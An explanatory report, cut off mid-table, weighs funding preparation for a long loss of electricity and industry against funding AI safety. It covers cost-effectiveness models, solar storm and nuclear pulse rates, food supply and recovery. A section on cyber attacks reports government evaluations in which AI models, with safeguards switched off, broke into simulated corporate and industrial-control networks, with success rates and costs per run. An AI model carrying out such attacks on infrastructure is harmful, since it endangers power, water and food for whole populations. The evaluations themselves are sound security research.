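# Preparing for the collapse of industrial civilisation compared with AI safety as a use of money

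## What industrial collapse means and why it is compared with AI safety

A loss of industry is an event in which electricity and the machines that depend on it stop working for months or years, either worldwide or across about a tenth of world industry. An extreme solar storm could cause one, as could a coordinated cyber attack or the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons exploded at high altitude, which disables electrical equipment over a wide area. Some researchers argue that cheap preparations, such as plans, tested instructions for living without machines, and backup radio, would protect humanity's long-term future at least as cost-effectively as AI safety does. AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) is the main statement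 of this argument.

### When the grid fails and the sun still shines

One possible cause is a solar storm. In 1859 a large one, the Carrington event, damaged telegraph lines, the only electrical infrastructure of the time. A much stronger storm today could burn out the big transformers on long transmission lines around the world. Manufacturers build these transformers to order, and a replacement takes months or years even in normal times. Oil wells, pipelines and refineries run on electricity, so the fuel supply would fail soon after the grid. Water pumps and sewage works would stop. Farms would lose fertiliser and diesel, and the world holds a few months of stored food. Denkenberger, who led a workshop on such scenarios in London in 2018, estimated that Americans farming by hand might get only a third as much food from the same land.

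Crops still grow after a loss of industry. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks the sun, but most factories and power stations keep working. Researchers propose preparing for a nuclear winter with resilient foods, which need little or no sunlight, such as seaweed or sugar made from wood. Some of these foods need working factories. People without electricity would instead need hand tools, draught animals and a way to move food to people or people to food.

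Industrial collapse also differs from an ordinary blackout, mainly in length. *Power Outage/ or Blackout*, a terminology entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), cites an American usage in which a "long-term" interruption starts at 72 hours. In the model behind *Assessing the impact of catastrophic electricity loss on the food supply chain*, food availability worsens as the outage lengthens, and an electromagnetic pulse over most of the continental United States could cause famine if recovery took a year.

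In the smaller version, about a tenth of world industry stops. A solar storm the size of the Carrington event might black out only the high latitudes, and a single electromagnetic pulse might black out only part of one continent. Countries with working industry could then send food, fuel and generators, do nothing, or invade. Denkenberger and colleagues leave open which of these would happen.

Loss of civilisation goes further than loss of industry and means the breakdown of cities, government and large-scale cooperation. Denkenberger and colleagues use the term "anthropological civilization" for, roughly, cities or cooperation beyond the clan. Losing industry need not lead to this breakdown. *Non food needs if industry is disabled* finds that survivors could refit ships to sail by wind, move people towards food, and meet the non-food needs of nearly everyone in the short and medium term.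 This finding covers only what is physically possible, and frightened people without phones or news might not manage it. The groups at Denkenberger's workshop, who considered an electromagnetic pulse over the eastern United States, repeatedly raised public order, asking whether the government would stay in control, whether people would riot, and whether food would reach the cities in time even if there was enough of it.

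A society that fell apart for some other reason could also lose its industry as a result. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) points out that many kinds of power plant need fuel deliveries and replacement parts that are hard to make without modern supply chains.

Denkenberger and colleagues think a loss of industry is unlikely to kill everyone directly. They still count it as an existential risk, a term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord classifies a collapse from which humanity never recovers as one of the three main types of existential catastrophe. The worry is that a loss of industry could lead to the breakdown of civilisation, which may then fail to recover, or recover with worse institutions and values. Preparing for a loss of industry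 belongs to plan B in Foresight Institute's *Collapse Scenarios & Interventions*, the announcement of a talk by Denkenberger. Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe, and plan B is to prevent the loss of civilisation if the catastrophe happens anyway.

### Causes, long-term value and the margin

The comparison with AI safety comes out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with limited money and time. They divide the world's problems into cause areas, such as global health, pandemics or AI safety, and ask which should get more. They often judge a cause area by its importance (how much the problem matters), tractability (how easily people can make progress on it) and neglectedness (how little others already do). Denkenberger and colleagues note that these criteria fit a particular remedy awkwardly, since one risk can have many remedies. This affects their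 own comparison, because AI safety is a whole cause area, while industrial-loss preparation is one bundle of cheap measures against a danger that governments could also reduce by hardening the grid or avoiding nuclear war.

Some people in the movement accept longtermism and judge causes by their effect on the very long run. They think the welfare of people living a thousand years from now counts about as much as that of people alive today. Humanity might last for thousands, millions or billions of years, so they conclude that most of what is at stake lies in the future, and that an event closing off that future is far worse than its death toll suggests. A donor who doesn't value future welfare this way has little reason to care about a ranking of causes by their long-run effects.

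Because nobody can put an absolute figure on everything humanity could still achieve, Denkenberger and colleagues treat that total as 100% and measure a catastrophe's harm as the percentage it removes. The percentage is an expected value, so a one-in-ten chance of extinction and the certain loss of a tenth of humanity's potential both count as a 10% loss of long-term value. The measure is wider than existential risk, since it includes futures in which humanity survives and rebuilds but does somewhat worse than it might have.

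The last idea is the margin, which is the point a cause's funding has reached. The marginal dollar is the next one given to that cause. Early dollars usually achieve more than later ones. Denkenberger and colleagues would begin by collecting instructions for making hand and animal-drawn farm tools without industry, and by giving them to some governments and to owners of disconnected shortwave radios. That would cost very little, while building a radio network and testing the instructions on people who have never farmed would cost much more. A donor deciding where to give today needs to know what the next dollar would achieve, because a cause with an excellent record may have few cheap opportunities left. AI safety has received far more money than preparation for industrial loss, and much of the case for preparation depends on that difference.

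### From emergency food to industry

The argument began with research on food. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Denkenberger (2018) updated his earlier estimate of the value of developing foods for a world without sunlight and compared it with the Oxford Prioritisation Project's model of AI safety. Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, filled in a second version with his own numbers. That same year, the audience at a presentation on a worldwide loss of industry at EA Global, an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, answered poll questions about the long-term harm such a loss would cause with and without further preparation.

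In November 2019 Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues posted a draft, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. It contained two models with nearly the same structure. Most of the inputs came from Denkenberger and the conference poll in one model, and from Sandberg alone in the other. The journal version appeared in September 2021. The food paper, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), came out last, although work on it had started earlier. It compared resilient foods with the same model of AI safety.

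Denkenberger and his co-author Ross Tieman had a stake in the comparison. They worked at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that had done nearly all the direct work on preparing for a loss of industry and would be an obvious recipient of new money for it. The authors addressed this concern in advance by pointing out that two of the four had also published on AI safety and that one of the two models drew on opinions from outside their field. This reduces the concern somewhat, but the outside opinions came from people who had just heard a presentation on the subject.

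### Why AI safety is the yardstick

Denkenberger and colleagues chose AI safety because people who work on existential risk commonly regard advanced AI as the greatest such risk, and because it received more money than any other from the philanthropic organisations in that community. The concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do every human task at least as well as people can, including improving its own programming, and that might have goals that conflict with human interests. If preparing for industrial collapse compared well with the community's leading cause, there would be a strong case for adding it to the causes the community supports. Denkenberger and colleagues could have used asteroids, climate change or pandemics for the comparison, but the community ranks those risks lower, so a favourable result would have been less useful to its donors.

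They also had a more practical reason for the comparison. Hardly anyone has a feel for a measure like "a tiny fraction of the long-term future per dollar", and a ratio to something donors already pay for is easier to grasp.

A ratio, however, depends on how good the alternative is. In a review of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, one evaluator objected that a mediocre case for resilient foods would look excellent beside an exceptionally poor case for AI safety, and asked for a comparison with doing nothing. The authors replied that they had also reported the value of resilient foods per dollar in absolute terms, and that they would have used the value of the last dollar spent by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of existential-risk work, if anyone had published it in time. The objection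 also applies to the industry paper, because both papers use the same AI model. If that model undervalues AI safety, preparation looks better in both by the same factor.

In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) explained that they wanted the comparison to show the merit of resilient foods and attract further investment, not to move money away from AI safety. That statement concerns the food paper, but their position on industry was much the same. In the 2019 draft, Denkenberger and colleagues called AI safety the more important cause, said that more money in total should go to it, and argued for additional funding of both.

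However, Denkenberger and colleagues also wrote in the 2022 paper that if resilient foods were more cost-effective than AI safety, "they could be the highest priority". A donor with a fixed sum who believed resilient foods were more cost-effective would give the next dollar to them rather than to AI safety, whatever the authors intended.

### What "competing" can mean

Much of the apparent disagreement goes away once the word "competing" has a fixed meaning. It has at least three in this debate.

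Preparation may compete with AI safety by being better per dollar, meaning that the next dollar spent on it protects more long-term value than the next dollar spent on AI safety. The published models calculate only this comparison. Preparation could be better per dollar even if AI safety is the bigger problem and deserves more money in total, provided donors have already funded many of the best AI safety projects and almost nobody has funded the best preparation.

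Alternatively, preparation may deserve a share of the same budget. This is easier to justify, and Denkenberger and colleagues state that preparation need not beat AI safety to merit large-scale funding. They note that existential-risk donors already fund work on engineered pandemics and asteroids, for which published estimates of cost-effectiveness are much lower, though they add that the pandemic estimate was very conservative. This is a fair argument from consistency, but it will not persuade a donor who thinks those grants were mistakes or who trusts the low estimates less than Denkenberger and colleagues do.

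Finally, the two causes may draw on the same people and donors, so that growth in one shrinks the other. The overlap in staff looks modest, since preparation could hire existing experts in fields such as shortwave radio, who were not going to become AI researchers. The overlap in donors seems larger, because some of the money spent on preparation could have gone to AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity at the centre of the effective altruism movement, funded the research on industry. Denkenberger also credited an effective altruism donor lottery, whose winner decides where a pooled sum goes, with notable support for the work on food. He hoped to find new donors for both causes among people who do not much value the distant future, arguing that both also save lives in the present generation cheaply. If there are many such donors, the competition for money mostly disappears.

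### The formula

The value of preparation per dollar is a product of four factors divided by a fifth:

**yearly probability × protection period × share of long-term value lost × share of that loss prevented ÷ cost**

The yearly probability is the chance that a loss of industry begins in any given year. The protection period is the number of years preparation stays useful after someone pays for it, which is limited because radios wear out and officials who know the plan leave their posts. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of losses of industry during the protection period. If such losses are rare, this number is close to the chance of at least one.

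The share of long-term value lost is an average over all the possible outcomes of a loss of industry at today's level of preparation, including those in which civilisation does not break down and little lasting harm results. It therefore already includes the chances that civilisation breaks down and that it never recovers. The share of that loss prevented is the fraction that further preparation would remove. Cost is the price of the whole programme in dollars.

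The result is a fraction of long-term value per dollar. Denkenberger and colleagues express the value of AI safety in the same unit, so one can divide the first by the second. They apply the calculation to a worldwide loss of industry and again to the loss of a tenth of industry, and assume that one preparation programme serves for both. They also adjust for what ALLFED's work has already achieved, where the inputs allow it, and for moral hazard, the possibility that people who know of a backup plan take less care to protect the grid. The calculation gives the value of an average dollar across the programme, and estimating the value of the next dollar requires a further assumption about how quickly returns fall.

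Because the factors are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold. Someone confident that humanity would recover fully from any blackout will put the share of long-term value lost near zero, so the likelihood of a blackout and the low cost of the radios will hardly matter.

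## What could stop industry and how likely each cause is

The first factor in the formula is the chance that a loss of industry begins in a given year. Solar storms leave traces in magnetic records, ice and tree rings, so researchers can estimate how often large ones occur, although their estimates differ by a factor of thirty or more. There is no comparable record for nuclear pulses, attacks on grids or pandemics. Denkenberger and colleagues knew of no published probability for a worldwide cyber attack, a series of nuclear pulses or a pandemic that halts industry, so their figures for these causes are judgements.

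### How a blackout becomes a loss of industry

Grids fail from time to time and usually recover within a day. In March 1989 a solar storm shut down Quebec's grid and left about six million people without electricity for some nine hours. In April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, without a storm or attack, and operators had restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning. The grids recovered quickly in both cases because automatic protection had switched off lines and power stations before they suffered much damage. Spain could also draw power from France and Morocco to restart its own stations.

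A blackout is likely to last for months only if it destroys equipment that is hard to replace, such as the large transformers on long-distance lines. Replacing these is slow because each has to suit a particular site and voltage, few factories build them, and a finished one can weigh hundreds of tonnes, which makes it hard to move. In 2013 rifle fire disabled 17 transformers at a Californian substation that supplied Silicon Valley. Denkenberger and colleagues report that repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million, even with the rest of the economy working normally. After a worldwide loss of industry, the factories that build transformers would have no power either.

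The failure then spreads to other systems. Some stop within a day of losing electricity, while others last for days or months. A phone mast may have batteries for a few hours, whereas a hospital generator runs until its tank is empty. Deliveries of food and other goods fail as the remaining fuel runs out. Repair crews then lack fuel, phones and spare parts, which prolongs the blackout. Help from abroad would also be slow, since many of the cranes that unload ships are electric, as Denkenberger pointed out at his 2018 workshop. Nobody knows how far these failures would spread, because the blackouts of 1989 and 2025 ended long before fuel ran out.

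### Solar storms

A solar storm starts with a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of magnetised gas that the Sun throws into space. The cloud behind the Carrington event of 1859 took about 17.5 hours to reach the Earth. A cloud's effect depends on the direction of its magnetic field. If the field points south, it disturbs the Earth's own field and drives currents through long power lines into the transformers at their ends, which can overheat and burn out. *Short term Variability of the Sun Earth System* (2015) describes a very fast cloud that left the Earth magnetically quiet because its field pointed north. A strong cloud can also miss the Earth by chance. *Long-Lasting Extreme Magnetic Storm Activities in 1770 Found in Historical Documents* (2017) reports that one possibly as strong as the Carrington cloud did so in July 2012.

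Researchers compare storms by the Dst index, which measures in nanotesla (nT) how far the magnetic field near the equator drops. A more negative number means a stronger storm. The storm that blacked out Quebec reached −589 nT. The May 2024 storm, which caused no large blackout, reached −412 nT, according to *36Cl Concentrations from Polar Ice Cores Set New Constraints* (2026).

Denkenberger and colleagues cite two rates for a solar storm of Carrington size. David Roodman put the chance at about 0.033% a year, or once in 3,000 years, while Hayakawa and colleagues proposed an interval of less than a century, or more than 1% a year. Other researchers' estimates are spread across this range. *The Sun and Space Weather* (2022) extrapolates from storms between 1957 and 2016, and Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues (2012), in *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms*, extrapolate from storms between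 1976 and 2000. *Solar extreme events* (2015) compares two analyses, one of them by Pete Riley, that used essentially the same data but produced results that differ fourfold.

| Who made the estimate | Published figure | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, cited by Denkenberger and colleagues | 0.033% a year | 0.033% |
| *The Sun and Space Weather* | once in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| Yermolaev and colleagues | once in about 500 years | 0.2% |
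| Another team, cited in *Solar extreme events* | 3% per decade | 0.3% |
| Kataoka, cited in *Short term Variability of the Sun Earth System* | 4–6% per decade | 0.4–0.6% |
| Hayakawa and colleagues, cited by Denkenberger and colleagues | more than once a century | more than 1% |
| Riley, cited in *Solar extreme events* | 12% per decade | 1.3% |
| Curto and colleagues (for the flare), cited in *Long-Lasting Extreme Magnetic Storm Activities in 1770 Found in Historical Documents* | once in 90 ± 60 years | 0.7–3.3% |

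These figures are not all for storms of the same strength. Yermolaev and colleagues took the Carrington event of 1859 to have reached −1,760 nT, but later estimates are much weaker. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) gives about −949 nT for the Carrington event and about −907 nT for a storm in 1921, and finds that the storm of 1872 was comparable to both. If the Carrington event was weaker, storms like it should be more common. Extreme storms are also so rare that researchers estimate their frequency by fitting a curve to smaller storms and extending it. *Solar extreme events* warns that a simple extension overstates the risk if the very largest storms become rarer faster than the curve implies.

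The three historical storms are hard to reconcile with the low estimates. If storms of this size came once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of three or more in the 167 years since 1859 would be below one in a thousand. Even if we leave out the 1859 storm, because the count starts there, the chance of the other two is only about 1%. The strength estimates for the 1859 and 1872 storms each come from a single measuring station, so they could be wrong. Still, a rate of around 1% a year looks more plausible than 0.033%, and Denkenberger suggested the same figure in 2018 for a storm that blacks out the high latitudes.

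There is much less evidence about whether such a storm would cause a long blackout. No modern grid has been through a storm of −900 nT. Quebec's grid failed in a weaker one and was back the same day, so a Carrington-sized storm might destroy hundreds of transformers or might mostly trip switches. A 1% chance of the storm is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it stops a tenth of world industry for months.

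Stopping industry worldwide would take a much larger storm. Denkenberger and colleagues cite evidence of two storms in the past 2,000 years that were far stronger than Carrington's, and an estimate of 0.1% a year for a solar flare twenty times as powerful. Roodman's estimate for the smaller storm is 0.033%, so the giant event would be three times as common. The two figures can't both be right, and Denkenberger and colleagues note that the estimates disagree by orders of magnitude.

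The evidence for giant solar storms comes from fast particles that the Sun sends out in some eruptions. These particles create radioactive carbon in the atmosphere, which trees take up. *Extreme solar events* (Cliver and colleagues, 2022) lists five confirmed particle storms since 7176 BC, the largest in 774 AD, and three unconfirmed candidates. Five storms in about 9,200 years is a rate of roughly 0.05% a year, or 0.09% if the three candidates are included.

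However, magnetic storms burn out transformers, and these particles do not. *36Cl Concentrations from Polar Ice Cores Set New Constraints* reports no particle spike in polar ice for 1859, so one of the strongest magnetic storms on record came without an extreme burst of particles. An extreme burst may also be possible without a strong magnetic storm, and nobody knows how strong the magnetic storm of 774 was. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) uses the storms of 1957 to 2014 to derive a ceiling on magnetic storm strength of about −851 nT, which would make the 1859 storm roughly the worst possible. That ceiling looks somewhat too low, since the central estimates for 1859 and 1921 lie beyond it and 58 years is a short record for estimating a maximum. But if there is a ceiling anywhere near it, a solar storm that destroys grids worldwide is much less likely than it would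 seem from the tree rings.

### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

When the United States exploded a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific in 1962, the electromagnetic pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Denkenberger told his workshop that a pulse would destroy almost anything plugged into the grid, including computers. He added that in simulated tests, large vehicles tended to fail while smaller ones kept working. Such damage would make recovery harder than after a solar storm, which mainly threatens transformers and leaves most electronics intact.

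One or two nuclear weapons could disable a whole country, so Denkenberger and colleagues think a much weaker state might use them against a stronger one. Disabling industry worldwide would take several explosions over different continents, which could happen in a world nuclear war or if terrorists gained control of nuclear weapons.

Denkenberger and colleagues take their probability from a model by Barrett and colleagues of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which has a mean of 1.7% a year. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that many more pairs of countries could end up in a conflict with a nuclear pulse than in a full-scale nuclear war, so the chance of a pulse might be considerable. But 1.7% is already high. At that rate, the world would have had only about a 30% chance of avoiding such a war over the past 70 years. A full-scale war would also burn cities and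 darken the sky, which makes it a different and worse catastrophe than a loss of industry alone, although preparing for a loss of industry would still help. There is no estimate for the case that matters most here, an attack with pulses and few burning cities.

### A pandemic that keeps workers at home

A severe pandemic could stop industry by leaving too few people to run equipment that still works. Denkenberger and colleagues describe how this might unfold over several weeks. Illness, quarantine, fear and death reduce the staff at electricity companies. Ordinary storms bring down lines, and there are too few crews to repair them quickly, so small blackouts accumulate. Eventually electricity supply and demand fall out of balance, power stations shut down automatically, and too few workers remain to restart them. Phones, water and fuel supplies then fail, as in any other long blackout. City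 dwellers can't get food or water and start to leave, and people cooperate in smaller and smaller groups.

A government could interrupt this chain by sending soldiers to fill the empty posts, though they would need training to run a power station. Denkenberger and colleagues also raise the possibility that, if the disease were deadly enough, people might reasonably abandon industrial work because it brings them into contact with others, and a government would struggle to order them back.

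A milder pandemic could do regional damage if countries closed their borders for fear of infection and cut off others whose factories depend on imports. COVID-19 disrupted trade and kept a large part of the world's workforce at home, yet the major grids kept running. This is evidence against a collapse from a moderate pandemic, but only weak evidence about an extreme one, because COVID-19 was far less deadly than the disease in the scenario.

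### Attacks on the grid

The Californian shooting was a small attack with simple weapons. Denkenberger and colleagues think that a coordinated group could cause a regional blackout the same way, and that a large adversary could use drones to strike every power station and substation in a region. Doing this worldwide would take an enormous organisation. A worldwide attack would more likely be a cyber attack, perhaps combined with physical sabotage, because software can spread without such an organisation.

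Parts of such an attack have happened before. Hackers have caused a blackout in Ukraine, and the Stuxnet worm destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, which proved that malicious software can break machines as well as switch them off. Broken machines would stop industry for longer than a shutdown. Operators can restart a grid that has only been shut down, often by working the switches by hand, but if transformers and generators had burnt out, they would have to wait for replacements.

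No one has ever attacked every power grid at once. Grids differ in equipment, software and layout, so an attacker would need either one flaw that most of them share or a separate way into each. In 2021, finding a separate way into each would have required a great many skilled people working in secret.

### The yearly figures in the two models

Denkenberger and colleagues combine all these causes into one yearly probability for a worldwide loss of industry and another for the loss of about a tenth of it. The estimate for the smaller loss also includes a conventional world war and a loss of the internet, and they mention that governments might deliberately cut the power to stop a dangerous AI system. The yearly probabilities came largely from Denkenberger in the first of their two models, the poll model, and from Sandberg in the second, the Sandberg model.

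| Event and model | 5th to 95th percentile, per year | Mean, per year | Chance within ten years at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide loss, poll model | 0.01–1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Worldwide loss, Sandberg model | 0.05–0.15% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| Loss of a tenth, poll model | 0.1–10% | 3% | 26% |
| Loss of a tenth, Sandberg model | 0.1–1% | 0.4% | 4% |

The models differ less in their medians than in their means. All four inputs are lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values that pulls the mean up. The median for a worldwide loss is 0.1% in the poll model and about 0.09% in the Sandberg model. The poll model's mean is three times as high because it gives more probability to rates of 1% or more. For the loss of a tenth, the medians are 1% and about 0.3%, which is still a material difference but a smaller one than between the means of 3% and 0.4%.

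Only the solar part of these figures is supported by data. For a worldwide loss, the 0.1% a year for giant flares would account for all of either median, leaving nothing for war, attack or disease. This may be a coincidence of rounding, but it means that anyone who doubts the giant storms should either lower the total or explain which other cause makes up the difference. For the loss of a tenth, a 1% chance of a Carrington-sized storm would account for at most a third of the poll model's 3%, and only if every such storm did that much damage. The rest is Denkenberger's judgement about single pulses, regional attacks, pandemics and war.

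History provides a rough check on the larger figures. Since 1945 no event has stopped electricity across a tenth of world industry for months. The probability of eighty such years in a row is about 73% at Sandberg's yearly chance of 0.4%, 45% at 1%, 9% at 3%, and one in five thousand at 10%, the top of the poll model's range. The world has become more dependent on electricity and computers since 1945, so the danger may have grown, but it would have had to grow a great deal for a rate near 10% to be believable. The same check is almost useless for a worldwide loss, because eighty years without one are likely at both 0.3% and 0.09%.

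### Cyber attack after the tests of 2026

In 2018, Denkenberger listed a virus driven by narrow AI among the possible causes of a worldwide loss of industry. No AI system could attack a network by itself at that time, but several can now. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests them on simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview became the first to take over a simulated company network, which was small and weakly defended. AISI reported that a newer version of the model later completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. This range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs pumps, turbines and switches. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that earlier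 attempts had failed in the ordinary office network, before the models reached the industrial controls.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing the range with help from a security firm, and did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

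The 12 successes don't give a probability of grid collapse, because Zero Energy, despite its name, simulates a company's computer network and contains no power grid (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AISI also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Results on real software and hardware are less complete. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the hardest class, "Elite".

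More fundamentally, even a perfect score on this test would leave the yearly probability of a worldwide grid loss unknown. The test measures how often an attack succeeds once launched against one hardened but unwatched network. The yearly probability also depends on how many capable groups try each year and whether they can get into hundreds of different grids at about the same time, cross from office computers to the controls, and do damage that takes months to repair.

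Some of the other steps look easier than they did in 2021. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated industrial laboratory, where AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. They got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes and moved physical equipment. Real industrial networks are often poorly separated from office ones. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that figure from the security firm Forescout. Attackers are already looking for such openings. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes a campaign against water-system controls that their owners had left reachable from the internet.

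Cost is probably the biggest change. At $168 each, a thousand attempts like those on Zero Energy would cost $168,000. Attacking real networks with security staff on watch would probably cost more, but an attacker who wanted to strike many grids at once would no longer need a large team of experts. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first, and it is unclear which side gains more.

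Attackers' motives still limit the risk. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). For the next two years, it forecasts AI-powered ransomware attacks on British infrastructure, according to Constantin (*NCSC annual review*, 2026). Ransomware gangs want victims who can pay, and a state that brought down every grid would bring down its own. There are few groups that might want a worldwide collapse, but nobody has a good estimate of how many there are or how hard they would try.

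The 2026 evidence is therefore a reason to raise the yearly figures, though how much to raise them is a matter of judgement. If AI-assisted attacks added a tenth of a percentage point a year to the chance of a worldwide loss, the poll model's mean would rise by a third, and the Sandberg model's would more than double.

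## How much of the long-term future a collapse would put at risk

A loss of industry could kill billions of people and still leave almost all of humanity's long-term value intact, if the survivors rebuilt and their descendants lived as well as they would have otherwise. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be much worse than the deaths of 99% of people. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that anyone who accepts this has a practical reason to ask whether humanity would recover from a collapse.

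Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that a worldwide loss of industry would reduce the long-term value of the future by an average of 16% in the poll model and 7% in the Sandberg model. The 16% figure comes from a conference audience. Neither model breaks its figure down into extinction, failed recovery and a worse future. To judge the two figures, we have to consider each consequence of the collapse in turn, starting with hunger, and how much permanent harm it could do.

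### Harvests without fuel or fertiliser

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how harvests of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which together supply 57% of the calories people eat, would change if a catastrophe cut off industrial inputs. They fitted a statistical model to data on farmland around the world, relating the yield in each place to its fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They assumed that in the first year after the catastrophe, farmers would still have diesel for their tractors and roughly a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, but no electric pumps. From the second year, they would have only draught animals, manure and irrigation that works without motors.

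| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields fall most on the most industrialised farmland, by up to 75% in parts of Central Europe. In Africa, where many farmers use little fertiliser or machinery today, they fall by only about a quarter on average.

The real losses would probably be larger. The model leaves out seed supply for lack of data, but many farmers buy new hybrid maize seed every year from companies that would no longer be operating. It also assumes that farmers can get hand tools and know how to use them. In the model, rice yields rise by more than 10% when pesticides disappear. This looks plainly wrong, and Moersdorf and colleagues suspect that it may come from mismatched data.

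An earlier paper, *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016), assumed that losing industry would cut food production per hectare by 60%, based on a comparison of modern yields with those of Japan in 1870 and the United States in 1860. It calculated that farms could still meet 115% of human food needs if people ate almost no meat and halved food waste. This surplus is possible because people today feed a great deal of edible grain to animals, turn some into fuel and waste about a third of the harvest. If yields fell by 48%, as they do for wheat and maize in the newer model, farms could meet about 150% of needs with the same changes to diet and waste.

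But the food would be in the wrong places. Cole and colleagues found that if everyone stayed where they are, North America could supply 5,500 kilocalories per person per day and Europe only 1,300, well below what an adult needs. They therefore considered moving 280 million people out of Europe and 160 million out of Africa, mostly to North America and mostly in ships refitted with sails. They thought these ocean crossings would probably be unnecessary if people fished from sailing ships, extracted food from leaves and planted more land. But all of this takes time, and they estimated that the world's stored food would last about four months, and Africa's less than two.

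Food trade would also shrink. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) found that most countries would lose 25–50% of their imports of the main crops. The model cuts each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest, so an exporter that loses 40% of its wheat still ships 60% of its usual exports. But a government with hungry citizens would be more likely to ban exports altogether, and ships would need fuel or sails, so the loss of imports could easily be close to total in the first year.

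### How many people would die

Estimates of the death toll depend less on the harvest than on how people share food and how long the power stays off. *Assessing the impact of catastrophic electricity loss on the food supply chain* uses the Venezuelan blackouts of 2019 as a case study. In its model, fair distribution might prevent famine after a cyber attack on the American grid, but perhaps not after an electromagnetic pulse if recovery takes a year.

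Others expect far worse. Woolsey (2015), a former director of the CIA, warned a Senate committee that an electromagnetic pulse could kill up to 90% of Americans through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. He took the figure from a congressional commission. Power Magazine reports that he also gave a lower estimate of two-thirds, and that in either case the deaths would come within a year or so. He said the commission had covered the question only briefly, so these numbers deserve less weight than a model of the food supply would. But they aren't absurd, because New York could have a famine even after a good harvest if food couldn't be moved out of the Midwest.

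The physical evidence is consistent with worldwide outcomes ranging from a few hard years with limited starvation to the deaths of most people alive. If nine in ten people died, about 800 million would remain.

### Whether people would keep cooperating

This step has the least evidence to support it. Hunger does not always destroy government. During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, the city authorities kept issuing ration cards while hundreds of thousands of people starved to death. But Leningrad had the support of a functioning state, which sent in food across a frozen lake, and no city would have that support after a worldwide loss of industry.

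In an analysis of whether the collapse of civilisation would soon wipe out humanity, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) asked experts about a pandemic that kills half of humanity but leaves roads, power lines and buildings intact. Some, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding the world from scratch, thought that civilisation would probably collapse at that death toll or a lower one, because the modern economy has become efficient in ways that make it fragile. Most of the others thought that essential services might fail for a time in some regions but almost certainly not everywhere, and Rodriguez agreed with them.

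Her optimism applies only partly to a loss of industry. In her pandemic, half the people die and the machines still work, so each survivor has twice as much equipment and stored food as before. After a solar storm or a cyber attack, the machines would stop while more than eight billion people still needed food, so competition for it would be worst in the first months. But every police officer, farmer and engineer would be alive at the start, and a government that began rationing in the first week would have far more people to carry it out.

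### Why extinction is unlikely

Rodriguez examined three catastrophes of increasing severity and estimated whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
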